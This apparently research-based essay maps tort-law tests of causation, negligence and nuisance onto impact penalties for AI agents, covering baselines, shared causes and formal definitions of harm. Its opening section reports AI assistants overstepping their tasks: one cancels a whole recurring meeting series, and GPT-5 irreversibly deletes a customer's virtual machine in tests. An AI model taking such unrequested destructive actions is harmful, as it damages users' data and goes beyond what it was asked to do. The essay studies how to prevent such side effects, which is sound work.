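# Tort causation and nuisance law as a model for limiting the side effects of AI agents

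## Tort law and impact penalties: two ways to limit unintended harm

Tort law and impact penalties are two ways to limit unintended harm. Tort law is the part of the common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and other countries that inherited the English system) that deals with civil wrongs other than breach of contract. A court that finds a tort can award damages or issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something or to put it right. Impact penalties come from research on artificial intelligence (AI). The designer of an AI agent subtracts points from its score in proportion to how much it changes the world, hoping that the agent will do its job and leave everything else as it was. Researchers have worked on such penalties for about ten years, while judges have worked for centuries on similar questions about people: what a person caused, how far their responsibility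 extends, and how much their neighbours must put up with.

A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings and that its task did not call for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI assistants that handle email, calendars and support tickets, describes a user who asks an assistant to cancel one meeting in a recurring series. The assistant cancels that meeting and then the whole series. Anyone who checks only whether the meeting is gone from the calendar will mark the task as done. Some side effects are permanent. In tests on Microsoft's cloud service Azure for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software but may hold a customer's programs and data.

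### What a reward leaves out

Most of the theory of side effects comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards whatever collects the most reward over the long run. The reward is the agent's only information about what the designer wants.

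Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced the standard example of a side effect in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later someone puts a vase of water in its path. The designer rewarded it for moving boxes but not for sparing the vase, so the robot knocks the vase over if that is the quickest way through. More training would only make it hit the vase more reliably, because the fault lies in the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines side effects of this kind as those that would remain even if the agent found the best possible policy for its reward. The deleted virtual machine may instead have been a blunder, and a penalty on deletions does little to stop an agent that does not foresee the deletion.

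Adding the vase to the reward would leave out the agent's other possible side effects. Lindner and colleagues split a reward into a task part and an environment part. The designer can usually think through the task part, since the task is the reason for building the agent, but the environment part has to cover everything else that might happen along the way. They connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI that arises because a description of an action must specify both what the action changes and the far longer list of things that stay the same.

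Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward to a contract that tries to specify what an agent will receive for every action in every circumstance. Nobody writes such a contract. The parties overlook some events and decide that others aren't worth drafting for. Some events matter a great deal but no court could verify them, much as known learning methods can't implement some rewards. Even a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because neither side meant it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

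### The general form of the penalty

An impact penalty is a way around the list. The designer does not name the things to leave alone and instead charges the agent for change in general. Most proposals fit one formula, which Lindner and colleagues apply at every time step:

$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times d(\text{actual state},\ \text{baseline state})$$

The task reward is what the designer specified, here the points for boxes. The baseline state is the state of the world against which the agent's effect is measured. It is usually an inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start of the task (the initial version) or since the previous step (the stepwise version). The choice between these versions matters a good deal.

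The deviation measure, *d*, expresses the difference between the two states as a number. A crude measure counts the objects out of place. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a subtler measure called relative reachability, which counts the states of the world that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Breaking a vase rules out every state in which the vase is intact, while moving a chair rules out almost nothing, because someone can move it back. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals has changed.

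The remaining symbol, λ, is a number, zero or greater, that sets how many points the penalty subtracts from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

As an invented example, suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point per step. The straight route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six and spares it. Let *d* be the number of objects that are not as they would have been had the robot stood still, and subtract a penalty of λ*d* once, at the end. The straight route disturbs the vase and the box, so it scores 6 − 2λ. The detour disturbs only the box and scores 4 − λ. Standing still scores 0. The robot therefore breaks the vase if λ is below 2, takes the detour if λ is between 2 and 4, and stands still if λ is above 4. It stands still because moving the box also counts as a disturbance, and a simple count does not distinguish the change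 the designer wanted from a side effect the designer didn't mention.

In a room with one vase, the designer can find the workable range of λ, between 2 and 4, by hand. Other environments may have no such range. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small actions have large and tangled consequences, the agent either does nothing or, once the designer lowers λ enough to let it act, is no longer restrained by the penalty.

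The case for penalising change anyway rests on a 2019 observation by Rohin Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged most places to suit themselves. A large random change to a kitchen, for example, would probably make it worse. A penalty on change is therefore a rough stand-in for the missing part of the reward, and researchers have kept using it. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises its agent's negative effects against a stepwise inaction baseline.

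But the stand-in has a flaw that changing λ can't fix. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the vase story. In one version, the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. An object count would be one broken vase in both cases. A human mover would act differently in each without further instructions, because she reads her contract as including unwritten terms supplied by courts and custom. If she smashes the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on outside norms.

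Their subject is contract law, which governs the mover and the person who hired her. If the vase belongs to the neighbors, they have no contract with either of them, and their protection comes from tort law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds a similar gap in computer science, which has well-developed ideas about making an agent do what its principal wants and no more, but has done much less work on the third parties the agent encounters while doing it.

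### How a negligence claim works

Negligence is the tort that covers most accidents. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells a good example, the 1837 English case *Vaughan v Menlove*. Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land, and his neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire. Menlove said he would chance it, and built a chimney through the stack. The stack caught fire, and the fire destroyed the neighbour's property.

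A modern court would go through the claim in five steps, and the claimant has to succeed at every one.

1. **Duty.** The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. The usual starting point is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case from which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes the "neighbour principle": people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbour. A neighbour in this sense is anyone so closely affected that the actor ought to have had them in mind. Menlove's was one in both senses.
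2. **Breach.** The defendant must have taken less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Menlove argued that he was not clever enough to see the danger. The court held him to the ordinary standard all the same.
3. **Factual cause.** The harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. With no haystack there, the neighbour's property would have survived the day.
4. **Proximate cause.** This is the legal limit on which consequences a wrongdoer answers for; lawyers also call it scope of liability or remoteness. As Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, puts it, the court examines whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of the conduct. Fire next door was exactly what the neighbour had warned about. Had an arsonist lit the stack, the court would also have had to consider an intervening act, a later act or event that contributes to the harm and may relieve the first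 actor of responsibility.
5. **Damage.** The claimant must have suffered a loss that the law recognises. A haystack that never catches fire gives the neighbour nothing to claim for in negligence, however reckless its builder.

Lawyers divide the claim in different ways. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates British road rules into logic for self-driving cars, uses four elements, treating causation as a single element. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the UK Supreme Court set out six questions, including which risks the duty was meant to guard against. Gatehouse Chambers, in *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence*, stresses that the six questions are tools for thinking and do not replace the traditional elements.

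### How private nuisance differs

Private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with another person's use or enjoyment of land. Smoke, noise and smells are the traditional examples. A defendant who took every care can still be liable, because nuisance cases are largely about what the neighbour has to endure, while negligence cases are largely about the defendant's carelessness.

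The art museum Tate Modern lost in this way in the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023). The owners of flats opposite the museum complained that visitors on its viewing platform could see straight into their homes, and they asked for an injunction or, failing that, damages. The trial judge ruled against them. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court allows appeal by residents*, he thought the museum was making a reasonable use of its top floor, and the owners had chosen glass walls and could lower their blinds. The Supreme Court ruled for the owners by three votes to two. Lord Leggatt's leading judgment firmly rejected the idea that the reasonableness of the defendant's use is part of the test, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court restates principles of private nuisance* (2023). American courts give more weight to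 the defendant's reasons. Many of them follow the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential but non-binding summary of US common law, and balance the usefulness of the conduct against the harm.

Nuisance law is especially interesting for the design of agents because courts can issue injunctions. Negligence law mostly settles who bears a loss that has already happened, while a nuisance court must often decide how an ongoing activity may continue. An agent choosing what to do next faces a decision much more like the nuisance court's.

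### Who has drawn on law to guide AI systems

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, came closest to turning tort law into a rule of action. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. It requires that a car never *cause* an accident and that it leave enough margin for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. A rule against ever being in an accident would be impossible to follow, because a car with other cars on every side can't guarantee that none of them will hit it.

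They wanted a rule they could prove things about because road testing cannot establish the level of safety they were seeking. An hour of human driving carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. To show that a car had reduced this to one in a billion, a company would have to drive it some 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. They also required that the rule match how people understand the law, and that it not make cars so cautious that they block traffic. The same worry arises with the robot that stands still when λ is too high. Driving is a favourable case, though, because it involves few kinds of movement and people have long agreed on who is to blame for what, and neither is true of an office assistant's work.

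Rane makes a much broader proposal, that AI researchers should explicitly aim for models to behave as a reasonable person would. Courts judge people by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. This standard is stricter than average behaviour, since the average person sometimes texts while driving. A record of erratic behaviour does not lower the standard either. Rane argues that developers should not be excused because models are known to be erratic, just as Menlove was not excused because of his limited intelligence. The proposal would change what researchers measure, because they mostly count a model's mistakes and seldom ask whether a person could understand and work around them.

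Rane also acknowledges limits to the reasonableness standard. A Go program or a protein-folding model should not be limited to what a reasonable person would think of. Reasonableness also varies by place. An aerial system for spotting poachers that is built to American expectations may mistake a farmer defending livestock at the edge of a wildlife reserve for a criminal. The paper argues for a research goal and reports no experiment. It also does not explain how a designer would turn "reasonable" into a number that an agent can subtract from its reward.

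*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into three pathways. The first uses law as content, meaning that the system obeys the rules that would bind a human in its place. It would not, for example, make fraudulent claims when marketing a product. This pathway includes the proposal for law-following AI by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates as the view that designers should build agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The second pathway borrows methods of legal interpretation, such as reasoning from precedent, to help a system apply vague instructions to new situations. The third uses legal concepts and institutions as a structural blueprint. Agency law, for instance, has rules for when an agent must check with its principal. Kolt and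 colleagues present all of this as a lower bound on good behaviour, to combine with other methods of alignment.

Legal alignment in this sense is separate from the liability of AI companies, the subject of most writing on AI and tort. Ramakrishnan, for example, offers a qualified defence of negligence as the law to govern developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which most current AI products run. Liability concerns who pays after an injury, while Kolt and colleagues focus on how the system acts beforehand. Their approach does not require that the system be a legal person or that the law bind it. The two still affect each other, since a company that expects to pay for broken vases has a reason to build robots that avoid them.

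### Pairing the questions

Existing work therefore compares tort law and side effects only in parts, through a duty of care for cars, implied terms for a robot with boxes, and a reasonable person standard for language models. No published work appears to match each part of an impact penalty with the legal test that serves the same purpose. The pairing below is an attempt to do so. In the terms of Kolt and colleagues, it is mainly a structural blueprint because it borrows the order in which courts address questions, though some legal content is also needed when a designer has to decide which interferences are unreasonable.

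| Question | In tort law | In an impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What did this actor change? | Factual cause | The baseline |
| How far do the effects reach? | Foreseeability | How far ahead, and in what detail, the agent counts effects |
| What if others act in between? | Intervening act | How the agent counts effects that pass through other agents |
| Which changes matter, and how much? | Unreasonable interference | The deviation measure, *d* |
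| What does harm cost the actor? | Damages, or an injunction that forbids the act | The exchange rate, λ |

The fit is uneven because only three of the entries on the right are terms in the formula. The formula has no separate term for how far effects reach or for the part other agents play. A designer settles both, often without noticing, when deciding how the agent predicts the actual and baseline states.

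The table has no row for duty or breach because the penalty applies to every deviation, careful or careless. This makes it closer to strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm without proof of fault. A mover who breaks a vase despite taking every sensible precaution has not been negligent, but the robot would still receive the penalty of λ × *d*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did the opposite for their cars. They formalised breach in detail and attached no penalty to harm, so a car that follows the rule meets the model's requirements even if someone then drives into it.

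## But-for causation and the choice of baseline

Courts decide factual cause with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had not committed the wrongful act and everything else had stayed the same. Let $Y_a$ be 1 if harm occurs when the defendant does $a$, and 0 if it does not, and let $Y_{a'}$ be the same for some other act $a'$ in the same circumstances. Then $a$, rather than $a'$, is a but-for cause of the harm when

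$$Y_a = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Y_{a'} = 0.$$

Evidence establishes what the defendant did, but someone has to choose the alternative $a'$ to compare it with. This alternative plays the same role as the baseline in an impact penalty.

### Baselines as but-for questions

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the usual candidates for a baseline. They assume that the agent always has a "no-op" available, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state of the world at step $t$ if the agent had followed its own policy for the first $k$ steps and taken only no-ops after that. The baseline state $s'_t$ can then be any of these:

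| Baseline | Formula | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s'_t = s_0$ | The world as the agent found it |
| Initial inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$ | The world now, had the agent done nothing from the start |
| Stepwise inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The world now, had the agent skipped only its last action |

The starting state is a poor baseline because the world also changes on its own. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, and it could get there just as quickly without touching the belt. When penalized for changes from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would have counted as a change. An inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with what would have happened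 if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

A penalty with an inaction baseline is therefore a but-for test in which $a'$ is always "do nothing". If the deviation measure *d* is 1 when the actual world contains a harm that the baseline lacks, and 0 otherwise, the agent is penalized exactly when it was a but-for cause of the harm. Subtler measures use a quantity instead of a yes or no. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) similarly describes a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise happen.

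The initial and stepwise versions differ in how much of the agent's past behavior they remove from the baseline. Suppose a robot breaks a vase at step 3 of a ten-step task. Under the initial version, the vase stays whole in the baseline throughout, so the robot is penalized at each of the eight steps from 3 to 10. Under the stepwise version, it is penalized once, because the baseline for step 4 starts from a world in which the vase is already broken. Repeated penalties give the robot a reason to undo its effects, which is only sometimes desirable.

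The stepwise version also misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later, it also breaks in that step's baseline, so the comparison shows no difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the actual world and the baseline world forward using only no-ops, and compare the outcomes.

Even "doing nothing" has more than one meaning. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the actual world with one in which nobody had ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that this world differs from one in which the agent is present but idle, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, a robot standing motionless in a doorway still blocks it.

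### Careful conduct as the baseline

Negligence law usually compares the defendant's conduct with reasonable care, not with doing nothing. By the time a court reaches causation, it has already found that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and it asks what would have happened if he had. Suppose a driver doing 50 in a 30 zone hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The child would be unhurt if the driver had stayed at home, but that does not establish causation. The court asks whether a driver doing 30 would have hit the child too. If so, the speeding did not cause the injury.

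This difference is crucial for an agent driving on a motorway because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, a car whose driver does nothing will probably crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which assumes a new lapse into inaction at every step, but it also affects the initial version if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving.

The resulting problem depends on the deviation measure *d*. If *d* counts every difference from the baseline, the agent is penalized for steering, because staying in lane is a large deviation from a wreck. If *d* counts only losses, as relative reachability does, the agent isn't penalized for steering, but it also isn't penalized for any damage that the crash would have done anyway. For example, if its inaction would have wrecked the car in front, the agent could scrape that car without penalty.

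A careful-conduct baseline, the state a careful driver would have produced from the same position, fixes both faults. The agent then receives no penalty for staying in lane and the full penalty for the scrape. The general formula allows this, since Lindner and colleagues define the baseline as the result of any "default" or "safe" policy.

The drawback is that someone has to specify careful conduct. Lindner and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge, but they warn that this can take a long time and is not always feasible, and regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. A judge has an easier job because she specifies careful conduct for one set of facts, after the event, with witnesses to tell her what the defendant could have done. The designer's policy has to return an action in every state the agent might enter, and a designer who already had a policy that drove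 carefully in all of them would have little need for the agent.

A cruder policy may be enough. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a self-driving car that flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops if its driver ignores a request to take over. Engineers can specify this policy, and it is much safer than letting go of the wheel. The equivalent for an office assistant might be to leave the mailbox alone and send the user a question. But a careful driver doesn't stop on a clear road, so a measure that counts every difference from this baseline would still penalize an agent for making normal progress.

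Careful conduct also causes some harm, which cancels out in the comparison. Even a careful lorry driver wakes people at night, so an agent that drives the same lorry just as carefully receives no penalty for the noise.

The choice of baseline decided the UK Supreme Court case *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), a private nuisance claim about Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant. The knotweed had spread from the council's land to a neighbouring plot well before Marc Davies bought the plot in 2004. He had no claim at that time. By 2013, enough public information about knotweed was available that the council knew, or should have known, of the risk to him, so its failure to treat the plant became a nuisance. The council started a proper treatment programme in 2018. Davies claimed £4,900 for the loss in his land's value that remained after treatment. The Court of Appeal ruled that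 he could recover it, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

If the knotweed had never left the council's land, Davies would not have lost the £4,900. But the council's breach of duty began only in 2013, so the court compared the actual world with one in which the council had treated the plant properly from then on. By 2013 the knotweed had already spread to Davies's land and reduced its value, so the breach was not a but-for cause of the loss. Although this was a nuisance case, the court used careful conduct as the baseline, because a landowner's liability for a plant that spreads by itself depends on what the owner ought to have done about it.

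Davies also argued that the stigma of knotweed fades, so treatment in 2013 would have left his land worth more by 2018. The judges rejected this because he had not pleaded it and had no evidence of the difference in value. A claimant who cannot describe the alternative world in enough detail loses. This rule is reasonable for a trial but would be dangerous for an agent, because an agent that counted only the differences it could establish would be least restricted in the situations it predicted worst.

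### When each of two causes is enough

The but-for test is known to fail when each of two acts would have caused the harm on its own. Suppose two factory agents, A and B, each release 10 units of waste into a river at the same moment, and 10 units are enough to kill the fish. Either release alone would have killed them, so neither is a but-for cause. With an inaction baseline, each agent's penalty is likewise zero, because the fish would have died even if that agent had done nothing. Using careful conduct as the baseline doesn't help, because it still changes only one agent's behaviour at a time. A deviation measure that counted units of waste would register each agent's 10 units, but it would register them just as strongly in a river with no fish.

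The zero penalty also gives each agent a reason to pollute when it expects the other to. Suppose an agent earns 3 points by releasing the waste and loses 8 if it is penalized for killing the fish. If A expects B to hold back, releasing would bring A 3 − 8 = −5 points, so A holds back too. If A expects B to release, A expects no penalty and gains 3 points by releasing as well. If A thinks B will release with probability *p*, A's expected penalty for releasing is 8(1 − *p*), so A releases once *p* is above 0.625.

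American courts faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Kingston v Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 decision of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, a fire from a locomotive joined another fire and destroyed the claimant's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, and the court held the railway liable for the whole loss. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts now states the general rule that if each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause.

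English judges reach a similar result. 2TG's *Causal uncertainty in PI claims* (2022), slides from a barristers' chambers, gives the example of several wrongdoers who pollute a stream and cause an injury that can't be divided among them. Each is liable for all of it. The slides quote Lord Justice Laws, who explained that otherwise the claim against each wrongdoer would fail for lack of proof, which would be "the plainest injustice". His reason concerns compensation, but an impact penalty compensates nobody. The better reason for charging both agents is that otherwise each can count on the other's pollution as an excuse.

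The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a general test for such cases called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As formulated in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. A's release is a sufficient set by itself. Without the release, the set is empty and no longer sufficient to kill the fish. A's release was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was B's. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements the test as a computer program and gives an example in which producing loudspeakers and producing medicines both count as causes of the same harm.

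A programmer needs a definition of "sufficient", and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test doesn't give one. The paper uses a causal model to define a set of events as sufficient for a result if setting those events in the model produces the result.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

A causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that others influence. For the river, the variables are the two releases, *A* and *B*, and the fish, *F*, where *F* = 1 (dead) if *A* + *B* is at least 10. To predict an intervention's effect, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

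The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Their *Causes and Explanations* (2013) includes a case much like the river, with two arsonists and a dry forest. Halpern later changed the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In the version that Beckers and colleagues use, an event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

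1. The event and the result both happened.
2. The result would not have happened if *X* had taken some other value, possibly while some other variables stayed frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of *X* would have been enough (this matters when *X* is a combination of several events).

If no variables stay frozen, the second condition is the but-for test. Freezing deals with cases in which one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose A's waste reaches the river at dawn and kills the fish, and B's arrives at noon, when nothing is left alive. A's release is not a but-for cause, because B's would have killed the fish a few hours later. Now we add a variable for whether B's waste killed the fish. It did not, so we freeze that variable at "no". If we then remove A's release, the fish survive. A's release is therefore an actual cause, and B's is not. Beckers and colleagues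 make the same point with an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him.

When both lots of waste arrive together, freezing B's release at 10 units does not make A's release a but-for cause, because the fish die whatever A does. Only changing both releases saves them. Halpern's modified definition therefore treats the two releases together as the cause, and each one as part of it. Earlier versions of the definition counted each release as a cause by itself. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the modified definition to a forest that lightning and an arsonist set alight at the same time, and also finds a joint cause.

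Scaling a penalty requires a numerical measure of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes one that Halpern devised with Hana Chockler. An act's degree of responsibility for a result is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the result depend on that act. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the river example, *N* is 1 and each agent's responsibility is 1/2. The table shows A's score for releasing its waste when the penalty of 8 is scaled by its responsibility, alongside the alternatives. A always scores 0 if it holds back.

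| What A pays for | A's score if B releases | A's score if B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of which it is a but-for cause | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| Its degree of responsibility | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| The whole harm, if it is a NESS cause | 3 − 8 = −5 | 3 − 8 = −5 |

With these numbers, either of the last two rules makes A refrain from polluting, whatever it expects B to do. The half share would not be enough if polluting were worth more than 4 points to each agent.

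Halpern also defines a "degree of blame" for an agent that has to choose before it knows what others will do. It is the responsibility the agent should expect to bear, given what it knows or, as may matter more in law, what it should have known. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which, the one with live bullets bears all the responsibility, while each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

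All these verdicts depend on the model. Halpern notes that A can count as a cause of B in one model but not in a closely related one, and that smoking can never count as a cause of lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. He considers this dependence an advantage, because people can argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do in court. An agent deciding what to do next usually has no opponent to challenge its model.

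Researchers still disagree about how to define actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) criticizes Halpern and Pearl's definitions for abandoning the idea of a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, which was one of Pearl's starting points. He combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity, and recommends one of the twelve results as a new definition.

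### A hundred small contributions

Now suppose that 100 agents release 1 unit each. Ten units are enough to kill the fish, so if one agent is removed, the other 99 units still kill them. Every agent's but-for penalty is again zero. The basic rule in section 27 does not cover this case, because no agent's waste would have killed the fish by itself. The Restatement's commentary extends the rule to such cases, with the example of three people who lean on a parked car and send it over a cliff, when any two of them would have been enough.

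The UK Supreme Court dealt with the same problem on a national scale in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), where it had to decide whether insurance policies covered businesses' losses from COVID-19 and the government's response to it. No single infection had been necessary or sufficient for the restrictions, but the judges accepted that each could count as a cause. As *The law of causation* recounts, they borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when about thirteen would have been enough.

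The NESS test gives the same result for the river. Any one agent's unit and nine others make a set of 10, which is sufficient to kill the fish. The nine others alone would not kill them, so all 100 releases are causes. Ninety other agents would have to hold back before any one release became decisive, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/91.

Suppose polluting is worth 0.05 points to each agent, or 5 points in total, and the dead fish still count as a loss of 8. With a but-for penalty, an agent that expects the others to pollute will pollute too, and the fish die for a total gain of only 5. With a penalty of 8/91, about 0.09, each agent does better not to pollute.

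But the shares do not add up to the harm. With exactly 10 polluters, every release is decisive, so each agent has a responsibility of 1 and their penalties total ten times the harm. With 100 polluters, the total is only about 1.1 times the harm. Each additional polluter reduces the others' penalties, which matters little when measuring responsibility but is an odd way to set penalties.

The problem arises because the harm has a threshold. If each additional unit killed one more fish, removing any agent's unit would save a fish, and the but-for test would work. English lawyers make a similar distinction between divisible and indivisible injuries. According to Mondaq's *indivisible injury the material contribution test*, a disease is indivisible if its severity, once someone has it, does not depend on their total exposure to what caused it. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), the Court of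 Appeal held that a claimant with such a disease can rely on proof that the defendant's breach materially contributed to it. The claimant still lost because he could not prove that the breach had contributed to his Parkinson's disease.

A simpler option for a company that runs all 100 agents is to use a baseline in which none of them acts. The fish survive in that baseline, so the group as a whole is penalized for killing them. If the agents belong to different companies, each designer controls only its own agents' part of the comparison.

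### Formal definitions of harm

The river example assumes that dead fish are a harm. Two papers from 2022 try to define harm itself, but they propose different baselines for comparison.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. If *U* measures how well off the person is, the harm done by an action is

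$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(\text{outcome under the default}) - U(\text{actual outcome})\}\big],$$

where the average is over whatever remains uncertain about the alternative world. An agent that wants to avoid harm then maximises $U - \lambda h$. This has the same form as an impact penalty. The default action supplies the baseline, and the deviation measure is the loss to one person.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. An agent that looks only at recovery rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the 20% of patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without treatment. With "no treatment" as the default, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment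 2.

Because the calculation keeps everything about the patient the same in both worlds, it also separates harm from risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 for an uncertain return that averages $100. An AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and refund her $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance either multiplies the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty, but never adds the $10. One that penalises harm heavily enough adds the $10, because this leaves Alice $10 better off however the market moves. Cancelling would harm her whenever the investment would have returned more than $80.

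Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default utility, the level of well-being a person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause, in Halpern's sense, of their being worse off than they would otherwise be. Their example is a diner who leaves no tip. An American waiter can expect a tip, so the diner harms him by leaving him below the default. In a country where people seldom tip, the waiter only misses a benefit, because the default is different even though the causal model is the same.

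They also analyse a self-driving car on a highway. It detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him far more seriously. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. With a default utility of 1, Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because the alternative was worse. Bob claims that he would have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If a model includes alerting him as an option, and his claim is true, the harm is strict.

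The formula of Richens and colleagues leads to the same dispute over what a careful car would have done. The harm is max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0 if the default is inaction and max{0, 1 − 0.5} = 0.5 if the default is an alert. Neither paper offers a general method for settling the dispute, and both treat the freedom to choose the default as a merit.

Beckers and colleagues object that under a default-action definition, the default action itself can never be harmful. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who does so may still prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction, and surely the drug has harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that they use the default only as a point of comparison and don't claim it is the right thing to do. To find out whether the drug was harmful, one should compare giving it with giving no drug.

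Their own objection concerns the freezing of variables. Suppose a soldier is drowning and an officer on the bank could try to rescue him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sniper kills the soldier. But if we freeze the first sniper at "did not shoot" and let the officer attempt the rescue, the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore counts as an actual cause of the death and, under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a harm. Freezing a variable correctly identified the first polluter, but here it leads to blaming an officer who could not have prevented the death.

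Richens and colleagues can also handle cases where one cause preempts another, by counting only the effects that run along certain paths in the model. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose whichever paths give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues accept that a person must choose the paths, and illustrate why with two cases that have identical causal models. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Most people would call only the first a harm, but a formula that uses only the causal model cannot distinguish the two.

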